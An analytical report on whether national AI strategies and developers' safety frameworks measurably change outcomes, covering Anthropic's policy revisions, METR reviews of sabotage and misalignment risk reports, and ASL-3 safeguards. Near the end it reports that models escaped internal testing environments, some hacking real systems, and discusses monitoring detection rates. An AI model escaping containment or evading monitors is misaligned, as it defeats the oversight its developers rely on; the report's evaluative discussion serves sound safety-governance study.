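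Frequent testing has a drawback too, as Anthropic found. A rushed test can be worse than a late one, because a company may release a model based on a result that understates the model's abilities. But Anthropic's three-day delay is limited evidence for testing less often. The company could have hired more testers instead of doubling the interval between tests, and it has not published evidence that the tests improved afterwards.

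Frequent revisions create a different problem. Anthropic released five versions of its policy within 134 days in 2026, so an outside reviewer checking a full year of its conduct would need to establish which version applied to each decision. Two of Anthropic's versions lasted only 27 days. A company that revised its legally required framework at that rate could replace a text before California's 30-day deadline for publishing it. Anthropic avoids this with its voluntary policy by promising to publish each version by the day it takes effect.

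Revision can also weaken the pressure on a company to prepare. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, wrote that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Promises could serve this aim without being unbreakable, as long as it would be "embarrassing to fall short". But a company will feel little embarrassment if it can change the standard shortly before failing to meet it. Anthropic recognises this danger in its list of safety goals and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

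Frequent revision can strengthen a framework's requirements as well as weaken them. In version 3.2, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report, but it also reduced the number of employees who had to receive the full text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

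One possible answer is to let a company adopt a stronger safeguard at once but make it wait several months before a weaker one takes effect, so that it could not relax a standard for a model it was about to release. The insider footnote would then have taken effect too late to apply to Claude Opus 4. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as loosening. Version 3.3, for instance, redefined the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model", which might make it stricter in some cases and looser in others. A board or an outside reviewer would be better placed to judge that than the staff who want to release the model.

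Most of the argument for revising policies quickly is an argument for reassessing models frequently. A developer can test every important model, publish the results and strengthen its safeguards without changing its policy, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It needs to revise the policy when the tests reveal something the rules don't cover.

Events are better triggers of a review than dates because models do not improve on a schedule, but an event can only trigger a review if somebody notices it. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks, so a rule requiring a review after every serious incident would not have triggered one during that time. A company may also be slow to conclude that a model is "significantly more capable" if that conclusion means more work. A fixed date is a useful backstop because it does not depend on anyone noticing or admitting anything.

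### What a strategy should change slowly

Some parts of a national strategy need stability more than frequent updates. A doctoral student takes four years or more to train, and a university will not hire professors for a programme that may disappear after the next election. Power lines for data centres take years to plan and build. Investors in data centres and AI firms want to know the rules will last long enough for them to recover their money. Canada's ten-year research funding suits such long-term work better than a yearly competition would.

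Measurements also need to stay consistent. Canada can judge whether it has met its target of 60% AI adoption in 2034 only if Statistics Canada keeps asking firms a comparable question. If officials changed the definition with every new kind of AI product, they could not tell whether more firms were using AI or more things counted as AI. They could add new questions while keeping the old one.

Other parts go out of date within months, including the list of dangerous abilities that a government tests for, the instructions for handling an incident, and the rules on which models an agency may buy. So do the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in American state laws, because developers can train ever more capable models with the same amount of compute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in the state's law, including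 that of a frontier model, though the legislature would have to make any changes.

A government can put the parts of its AI strategy that change slowly and those that change quickly in separate documents. Australia responded to the Medicare breach without needing a new national strategy. Its officials reviewed the arrangements for AI incidents, and Albanese accepted all their recommendations 52 days after his office learned of the breach. Ministers could keep research funding and adoption targets for five or ten years, report on them annually, and let a technical body such as an AI safety institute update its tests whenever a new model makes them too easy.

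## Whether national strategies have measurable effects

Governments have published plenty of evidence that they did much of what their AI strategies promised, but there is far less evidence that this caused changes that would not have happened anyway. Even ten years of annual reporting against the same target may not show whether a strategy made a difference. The most ambitious statistical study looks only at patents.

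### From output to impact

Suppose a government funds an AI research institute, which hires 100 researchers. The institute and its staff are outputs, meaning what the government did or paid for. Five years later the country has 1,400 AI researchers, up from 1,000. That rise is an outcome, a change in the country. The impact is the part of the rise that the institute caused. If the country would have had 1,350 researchers without the institute, the impact is 50, even though the institute employs 100 people and the total rose by 400. The institute may have hired its other 50 researchers from a local university.

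| Programme | Output | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | It opens and hires staff | The country has more AI researchers | Researchers who would otherwise have worked abroad or in another field |
| Free AI courses | Workers complete them | More people use AI well at work | Skills those workers would not have picked up by themselves |
| Government AI contract | An agency buys a system | The agency decides claims faster | Time saved compared with keeping the old system |
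| Data-centre zone | The government designates a site | Companies build there | Data centres that companies would not have built elsewhere in the country |

Nobody can observe the 1,350, because the country did get its institute. An evaluator has to estimate it, usually from otherwise similar places that had no such programme.

The first countries to adopt AI strategies are hard to match in this way. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were doing some of the world's most influential AI research long before Canada published its strategy in 2017. Comparing Canada with a country that had no strategy would attribute the results of decades of earlier research to the strategy. A strategy can also look less effective than it was, because a government may write one when its AI industry is already falling behind.

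Good comparison countries are also becoming scarcer. Most large economies are among the 95 countries that now have a strategy, so the countries without one are increasingly unlike the rest.

### Counting completed actions

Britain publishes an unusually clear count of the actions it has completed under its national AI plan. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the figure at 38 of 50 after one year, and a public dashboard gives the details. The count helps show whether officials did what they promised, but it weights every action equally, so a scholarship scheme would count as much as a supercomputer.

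DSIT makes a much larger claim about AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data-centre developers with planning and electricity. It credits the first five with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. But it also lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks, so much of the investment and many of the jobs are probably still only planned. DSIT gives no comparison for these figures. Companies are building data centres in many countries, and some would have built in Britain without the zones.

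Other British figures measure impact less directly than they appear to. DSIT reports more than a million AI courses delivered towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. A worker who took five short courses would add five to the number of courses delivered but only one to the number of workers trained.

DSIT's hospital figures would be easier to turn into evidence. A third of the health service's chest X-rays, 2.4 million scans, are now AI-assisted. If hospitals start using the software at different times, researchers can compare how quickly each one diagnoses patients before and after adopting it.

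The United States has a list of programmes launched under its AI Action Plan but no comparable score. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes the main ones, including the Genesis Mission for advanced AI research, a platform for federal agencies to try out generative AI, and GenAI.mil, a similar service for the armed forces. The Pentagon says GenAI.mil has passed 1.5 million active users. GovCIO Media suggests that the focus might shift in the second year from launching initiatives to measuring outcomes.

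According to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the government has not created the market the plan proposed, in which people could buy computing power immediately or for future delivery. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing computing power. These platforms differ from the proposed market, but if the government had opened that market in the spring of 2026, officials might easily have credited it with agreements that the companies reached without it.

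Earlier American policies show how slowly agencies can act even on binding requirements. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met their AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, three agencies had carried out four recommendations between them and the other 16 had carried out none. The agencies' lists of their AI uses, about 1,200 in all, were incomplete or inaccurate in places, which makes any later count of federal AI use less reliable.

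By then Trump had also replaced Biden as president and revoked Biden's main AI order, which contained more than 100 requirements. GAO still found 94 current requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. An evaluation of what Biden's order achieved could cover only the 15 months it was in force.

### What federal AI contracts can prove

An accurate count of outputs can still prove very little about a policy's impact. Denford and colleagues counted 472 federal AI contracts in 2022, 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. Over the same period, the number of agencies with at least one AI contract rose from 17 to 28, out of 441. The Trump administration has pressed agencies hard to adopt AI, but these counts alone don't show that federal policy caused the increase.

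To estimate what that policy added, one has to guess how many contracts there would have been in 2026 without it. Two simple guesses use the growth between 2022 and 2024:

- Growth by the same number: 961 + (961 − 472) = 1,450 contracts
- Growth at the same rate: 961 × (961 ÷ 472) ≈ 1,957 contracts

The policy added 293 contracts under the first guess but prevented 214 under the second. Three data points are too few to tell which guess is better, so these figures don't show whether the policy increased federal use of AI.

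Something other than policy was clearly helping to increase the number of federal AI contracts, which grew by about 35% a year between 2024 and 2026. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide spending on AI would rise 44% in 2026. The number of contracts and the amount spent are different measures, but most large organisations were buying more AI, whether or not a government had told them to.

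Suppliers also drove some of the federal growth. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes agencies that sought out AI from those that had set no specific requirement for it but bought it after companies introduced it. A strategy probably contributed little to the second kind of purchase.

The count also does not reflect differences in size. The National Archives' AI contracts were worth $110,000 in total, compared with $90 billion for the Defense Department. And a contract shows only that an agency agreed to buy a system, not how often or for how long its staff use it.

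A better test would measure the effect of one system on a specific result. A benefits agency with 20 offices could give new software to ten of them, chosen at random, and compare how quickly and accurately the two groups decided claims over the next six months. The difference would be a fair estimate of the software's effect, but it would not show whether the agency would have bought the software without a national strategy. Agencies are some way from running such tests, since those GAO spoke to did not regularly collect and share even informal lessons from buying AI.

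### What auditors have found

Audits mostly examine whether a government is managing its programmes properly. They rarely estimate impact, but they can rule it out by showing that a programme was never carried out.

GAO came close to such a finding in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on how the Defense Department carries out its policy on responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The department listed 378 uses of AI that month. Three people might still have improved some of those uses, but a policy with so few staff is unlikely to have much effect across all of them.

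British audits have repeatedly found that the government lacked the means to judge its own success. In March 2024 the National Audit Office (NAO) reviewed a draft strategy for AI in public services. The draft did not yet set out who was responsible overall, how the government would fund the work or how it would measure performance, according to the NAO's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*.

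Two years later, the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) similarly criticised a newer digital government plan for having no overarching metrics. The committee also found the data on digital spending too poor for ministers to make informed decisions. Without reliable costs, a government can't tell whether a programme was worth the money, even if it knows the programme worked.

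Both plans concern the government's own services, where ministers control the staff and keep the records. It is even harder to measure the effects of a national AI strategy on private firms.

The committee also objected to a widely used estimate that digitisation could save the public sector £45 billion a year, which it called hype. A month later, the NAO called for better workforce planning to secure the same £45 billion (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*). The estimate may prove right, but it is a projection and so is no evidence that digital technology or AI has saved anything yet.

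### What a measurement plan needs

A government has to decide what to measure before its programmes start, because it can't go back and survey firms as they were. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing indicators and tries it on Brazil's strategy.

One study started with 56 candidate indicators from a Brazilian research centre and looked for them in the AI strategies, or equivalent documents, of 12 other countries. It added useful indicators from those documents, dropped rare ones and ended with 30. These include the number of companies using AI, AI patents, researchers, start-ups, public and private investment, and public opinion of AI. The study then matched each indicator to the nine themes of Brazil's strategy.

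Only five of the 12 countries relied on indicators systematically: Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea. France, India and Britain planned to define some later. Australia, Chile, China and the United States neither used them nor planned to. Most of these documents date from between 2016 and 2021, and some governments have since become more precise. China's AI Plus plan, for example, sets percentage targets with dates.

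A plan with many indicators is not necessarily sound. Argentina's strategy had more than 70 but did not name their data sources, so officials might have had no data for them. Pelissari and colleagues want indicators that officials can collect easily and update regularly. They also use the matching to look for gaps. Three of their 30 indicators, including revenue from AI products and the number of large computing centres, did not fit the structure of Brazil's strategy, which suggests that its drafters had overlooked those subjects.

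That last test is fairly weak, because Pelissari and colleagues recorded only whether an indicator matched a theme, not how well. They acknowledge that Brazil's themes are so broad that other sets of indicators would also have fitted them. They recommend that Brazil define its goals and actions more precisely, and note that its strategy did not initially specify who would carry out each action.

For the number of AI researchers, a sound plan would therefore specify who counts as one, which body collects the figure and how often, the starting figure, and the government's target for a given date. Officials could then measure the outcome reliably.

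The 30 indicators still could not measure the impact, since none has a comparison group. Canada's own indicators have the same limitation. The ones Pelissari and colleagues found, such as the number of AI companies, funding for start-ups and the migration of people with AI skills, describe the country's AI sector but don't show how much of it the strategy created.

Adding a comparison need not be expensive. A government that funds researchers could also track the applicants it narrowly turned down. If those applicants stayed in the country and produced as much as the funded researchers, the money probably made little difference.

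### A comparison of 42 countries

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to estimate the impact of national AI policies. They describe it as the first study of how AI policies affect AI innovation. They followed AI inventors in 42 countries through about 1.57 million patent filings from 2006 to 2019. They compared how inventors' work changed after their country's first national AI policy with the change among inventors in countries that had no such policy yet.

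Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose inventors in a country with a policy go from 1 patent a year to 1.20, while those elsewhere go from 1 to 1.32. Economists use 1.32 as the estimate of what the first group would have done without the policy. Since 1.20 is 9% below 1.32, the estimated effect is −9%, even though the first group filed more patents than before. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

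| Measure, per inventor | Estimated effect of a country's first AI policy |
|---|---|
| Share of patents that are novel | Up 2.8 percentage points |
| Number of novel patents | Up 3.4% |
| Number of patents | Down 9% |
| Average later citations per patent | Down 30% |

A patent counts as novel if nobody filed a closely similar one in the same year. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that governments encouraged riskier research, which produces fewer patents at first but may lead to more breakthroughs. Novel patents were indeed more likely both to receive no citations and to be among the most cited.

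Two checks make it less likely that the results are a coincidence. The estimated effects on patents unrelated to AI were much smaller, and most were too small to distinguish from zero. When Liu and colleagues replaced countries' real policy dates with random ones, only about 3% of the trials produced a comparable fall in patents.

The evidence that national strategies produce the breakthroughs they promise is weaker. Eight years after a country adopted a policy, its inventors were producing more patents in the most-cited 1% than the comparison group, though still fewer patents overall. But the data only cover filings through 2019 and the earliest policies date from 2011, so the eight-year result can only come from countries that started in 2011. One of them is the United States, and its results may not apply to other countries.

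The study is also weaker evidence about national AI strategies than its subject suggests. Liu and colleagues date American AI policy from the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, five years before the US government published its first strategic plan for AI research. The earliest national strategies, from 2017, had at most two years to show an effect. The number of policies is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues give it as 120 in one place and 188 in another, for slightly different periods.

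They also found that countries whose number of AI inventors was already falling were more likely to adopt AI policies. They reasonably don't blame the policies for that fall, but the finding fits poorly with their argument that governments were pursuing AI's potential rather than responding to a slump. Inventors who lose their colleagues may become less productive, in which case some of the 9% would be a result of the problem the policy was meant to fix.

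The results differed by type of policy. Policies that provided strategic direction and oversight had little effect on patents, while grants, investment and infrastructure produced the shift towards novel work. An unfunded strategy resembles the first type, so this is some evidence that a strategy's funding matters more than the document itself.

Ethical guidance and regulation were associated with fewer patents and less novelty. However, most of those policies were European, so other features of European economies could explain the association. Liu and colleagues call for more research on this. Patents are also a poor measure of whether rules meant to make AI trustworthy are working.

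### Pilot cities in China

Cities within one country share a national government and legal system, so they can be easier to compare than countries. In 2019 and 2020 China's science ministry set up 18 "innovation and development" pilot zones for AI, according to *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*. Several studies compare places with and without a zone.

*Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026) covers 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and estimates that the zones raised an index of urban resilience, roughly a city's ability to withstand shocks, by 0.038. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds that companies in the same zones faced a lower risk of a share price crash.

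The government did not choose the cities at random, so a city with an ambitious mayor or a strong university might have pulled ahead even if it had not been chosen. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, which examines a separate set of zones for applying AI in industry, acknowledges systematic differences between pilot cities and the rest and adjusts for those it can measure.

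A zone may also gain at another city's expense. Suppose a pilot city and an ordinary city each have 1,000 AI engineers, and 100 move from the ordinary city to the pilot city. The pilot city now has 1,100 and the other has 900. A simple comparison would show the zone adding 200 engineers, although the national total is unchanged.

Studying one policy's effect on many outcomes also raises the chance of finding an effect that isn't real. If researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes on which the zones had no effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive in each test, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Journals are more likely to publish a false positive than the tests that found no effect.

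China's national strategy applies to every city in the comparison, so even a perfect study of the pilot zones would not measure the strategy's effect. It could show only what a city gained from also being a pilot.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The sceptical view, that strategies mostly describe what would have happened without them, is most convincing for AI adoption. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that differences in adoption between countries largely follow national income and the share of white-collar jobs. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that use of Claude rises strongly with income. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, and India 0.27 times as much. India published its strategy in 2018, a year before Singapore, so an early strategy wasn't enough to put a country ahead.

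Neither work tests whether strategies have an effect. Even if every strategy raised adoption by a tenth, adoption would still rise with income in much the same way. But a government that points to high adoption as proof of a good strategy first has to show that the country is doing better than others with similar incomes and a similar mix of jobs.

The case that national strategies have effects is stronger where the government pays for something that companies would not. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer gives researchers free computing power, which few companies would provide on that scale. It is still hard to tell which strategy led to it. DSIT counts the computer's launch in July 2025 as progress on its January 2025 plan, but the previous government had announced the machine in 2023.

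Strategies can also redirect money a government would have spent anyway. Liu and colleagues report that AI's share of awards from the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of research, rose from about 7% in 2010 to about 10% in 2012, after the robotics initiative began. The timing is consistent with the presidential initiative having contributed to the rise, though the foundation might have moved towards AI without it. Liu and colleagues also found that government-funded AI patents in the United States were more likely than others to be novel, but less likely to be among the most-cited 1%.

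A strategy's effect on attention is harder to measure than its effect on spending. It may lead a minister to ask about AI at every budget meeting, or persuade a student to choose AI over physics, and no statistical study is likely to detect that. New strategies also often coincide with a new minister and a new budget, which makes their effects hard to separate. A lack of proof therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of failure, but these difficulties don't justify a government's claim of success either, since they would also exist if the strategy had achieved nothing.

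Governments could make the effects of their strategies easier to measure by staggering the start of their programmes. If 60% of Canadian businesses have adopted AI by 2034, the government will have met its target, but that figure alone won't show whether the C$500 million it gave to regional development agencies contributed. Starting the programme a year earlier in some randomly chosen regions would give Canada a comparison that no country now has for its national strategy as a whole.

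## Whether safety frameworks have measurable effects

The effects of safety frameworks are harder to measure than those of national AI strategies. A government can count the firms that use AI, but developers write safety frameworks to prevent certain events, and if a framework works there are no such events to count. Only about a dozen companies have a framework, and nobody can assign frameworks to companies at random.

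Suppose two developers have the same staff, computers, customers and half-trained model, but only one has a safety framework. A year later, the company with the framework has published a policy and several reports. These outputs could exist even if nobody in the company had read them. A difference in conduct would be better evidence, such as a month's delay, a filter on dangerous requests, or a test for an ability the other company never looked for. To learn whether the company was also safer, one could pay the same experts to attack both models and compare how long they took to get help with a weapon from each. If a third developer then adopted the same filter, the framework would also have had an effect outside its own company.

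One of these differences can appear without the others. A company can follow every rule in its framework and still make the same decisions, if the rules require only what it would have done anyway. It can also delay a model's release by six weeks without making the model any less dangerous.

### Following the rules

In October 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic reported four lapses. Besides the late and incomplete tests described earlier, it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without first changing the policy. It had also not designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

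Anthropic began tracking gaps in its methods after the incomplete tests and changed its policy after the other three lapses. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that amends a rule after breaking it will record fewer lapses the next year even if its staff work exactly as before. A fall in lapses is therefore evidence of better conduct only if the rules have stayed the same.

Such a list also depends on a company looking for its own mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic published a wider procedure for employees to report suspected breaches, which also lets them ask informally whether something counts as a breach. A yearly count of these reports would let outsiders track them over time, though a low count could mean either that there were few breaches or that staff were nervous about reporting them.

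METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In October 2025, METR (2025) examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

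METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agrees that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but calls the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on evidence that became available after the model's release, including its own tests. Waiting to see whether anything went wrong would not have revealed the flaw in Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which would be a small but traceable effect of outside review.

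These reviews assess whether Anthropic's arguments hold up, not whether it followed its procedures. Their terms have also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers mostly can't check those conclusions.

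Anthropic's dated safety goals are easier to follow.

| Goal | What happened | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Start unusually ambitious security research | Met by 2 April 2026, with two projects under way | Output |
| Report internally on how rules for keeping data could improve safeguards | Met on 29 March 2026; Anthropic decided in May not to set a follow-up goal | Output |
| Finish the first phase of the security research | Postponed from 15 May to 30 September 2026 | Output |
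| Find ways past its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays | Met on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027 | Measured ability |

The October result is the most informative because it includes a comparison with hundreds of participants in a programme that rewards people for getting past the safeguards. But finding more weaknesses reduces risk only once someone fixes them.

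Scoring a company by the deadlines it meets and misses can mislead. Ten days before the deadline for one goal, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted to put the same resources into a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. If it was right, meeting the original deadline would have raised its score but done less for safety.

Anthropic describes the goals as a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together. It dropped a follow-up goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would move that work along well enough without a public goal.

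Studying a wider sample of companies has meant looking at older promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The study scored what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security could score zero. The Seoul commitment to publish a framework is simpler to check, and by METR's count 12 of the 20 signatories have kept it.

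### Stronger safeguards in 2025

The best evidence that a framework changed a decision dates from 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. These included classifiers that screened requests and answers for help with weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model needed them.

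Anthropic had also published a plan for these safeguards on 15 October 2024, seven months earlier. The plan had four layers: limits on who could use the model and how, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a procedure for responding when someone found a new way to bypass the safeguards. A company could plan all this without a framework, but Anthropic's policy already required such safeguards for a future model, which gave staff a reason to start before they had the model.

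Other explanations for the safeguards are weaker here. No law yet required them, since California's law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models both took effect later. Classifiers also cost money to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an early version raised the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. Some business customers may value a safer model, but that would not explain why Anthropic added the safeguards to this model and not the previous one.

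Technical need is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a careful company without a framework might also have noticed that its models were getting better at biology. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing the work forward, though it has an obvious interest in believing so. The framework probably accounts for most of what Anthropic did in May 2025, but Anthropic could still change a requirement it was not ready to meet, and it narrowed the required protection against insiders eight days before the release.

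OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps that summer. On 17 July, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, as High for biological and chemical risk, though it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. At the start of August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for weapons-related help.

So within about ten weeks, three companies with different frameworks had responded to uncertain evidence of the same danger. The frameworks may explain this, but so may the timing, since the companies' models had all become capable at about the same time. A comparison with companies that have no framework would help separate these explanations. DeepSeek of China, which has no framework and is not among METR's twelve, published the weights of an updated reasoning model that May, so anyone could run it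 without the company's filters. But DeepSeek differed from the other three companies in many other ways, including its business model and the government it answers to.

OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 is more mixed evidence that frameworks have an effect. A developer with no framework would probably also have tightened its controls after its agents broke into another company. The framework's contribution is clearest in the formal finding that Astra was Critical, which required OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient before release.

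### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its own research changed several times as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares the successive filings with the company's safety documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | AI was speeding up progress, by less than a factor of two |
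| 26 October | First share filing | Anthropic might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic might "imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97 |
| 9 November | Report on the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
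| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version's statement that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public version could have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when its central estimate was just under it. Whether the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July was uncertain, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

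Securities law is the most likely reason Anthropic disclosed its finding where and when it did. A company selling shares in the United States can be liable to investors if its filing is misleading, and Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's review, published five days before the second amendment, may have added pressure.

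The framework still made some difference. A company without one would have had to warn investors about the risks of automated research, but it would have had no threshold to report meeting. Anthropic had set a threshold of a factor of two in advance, so it eventually had to state whether it had met it.

It is much less clear that the finding changed any decision about a model. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy lists the company's plans for automated research, such as recording and monitoring all critical AI development, but Anthropic was already working on those plans. Its May 2025 policy would have required it to make a documented case about the risks from misaligned models if it reached a comparable threshold.

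That older rule had an effect even before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the line, so when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 while maintaining that the model was below the threshold, which gave METR a detailed argument to criticise.

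### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the finding, Amodei announced three delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. It had restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson links the six weeks to a model's release, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay that applies them to pretraining.

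The pause on releases follows the usual logic of a safety framework, but Amodei's phrase "the standard that we believe more capable models require" could mean a rule set beforehand or a judgement made at the time.

Anthropic's policy does not explain the delay to pretraining nearly as well. The policy commits Anthropic to delay when it has a lead, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition was probably not met. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, even when not required to, so a pause that is consistent with the policy isn't evidence that the policy forced it.

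Commercial interest is a possible motive, because the delay may have improved Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise doesn't show why Amodei acted, and it may have had other causes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

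The delay also hurt Anthropic commercially, since six weeks would be nearly half its lead if a competitor were three months behind. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Amodei expects these to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Ordinary shareholders could do little to stop Amodei from delaying the model, because a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

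Anthropic was also under public and political pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that critics had just published a statement declaring the company unsafe. Democrats were about to take control of the House of Representatives. Calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also proposed legislation in the essay that revealed the delay, and his proposals were more credible coming from a company that had already accepted a delay.

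Amodei says Anthropic delayed because it wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained a more powerful model, and that no incident prompted the decision. The company's plans for the time fit this explanation, since it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Technical need therefore seems the best explanation for what Anthropic chose to improve, while outside pressure may help explain when it announced the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also cautious about the company's motives. He writes that it sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

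A delay also counts as a change only if the company would otherwise have been ready on time. If Anthropic's training data or computing clusters had been late anyway, six weeks of the delay might have made no difference. Developers could make such cases easier to judge if the product team recorded its planned dates and safeguards before the safety staff assessed a model, and left a copy with an outside reviewer. The difference between the plan and what happened would be a reasonable estimate of the assessment's effect, provided the team had not padded its dates.

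### Whether the risk fell

Frameworks have existed since September 2023, and no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind they address. This is very weak evidence that they work. Suppose the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 2% if frameworks do nothing and 1% if they work. The chance of three years without one is then 94% (0.98³) in the first case and 97% (0.99³) in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that frameworks work at 50.8%. It would take about 68 years without a catastrophe to raise the odds that they work to two to one.

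METR found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but this finding has a similar limitation. The risk may have been low because the safeguards worked, or because the models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, in which case the low risk was not due to the framework.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, in some cases hacking into real systems. All four named companies had frameworks, so having one was not enough to prevent this. Many framework rules apply when a company releases a model, but these models were still being tested.

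The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how many occurred. If one developer has 10 escapes by AI agents and detects 80% of them, while another has 20 and detects 20%, the second reports half as many as the first despite having twice as many. A framework that improves monitoring could therefore raise the number reported. Developers could correct for this by staging harmless escapes without telling their monitoring staff, then publishing the share the staff caught and the total number of agent runs.

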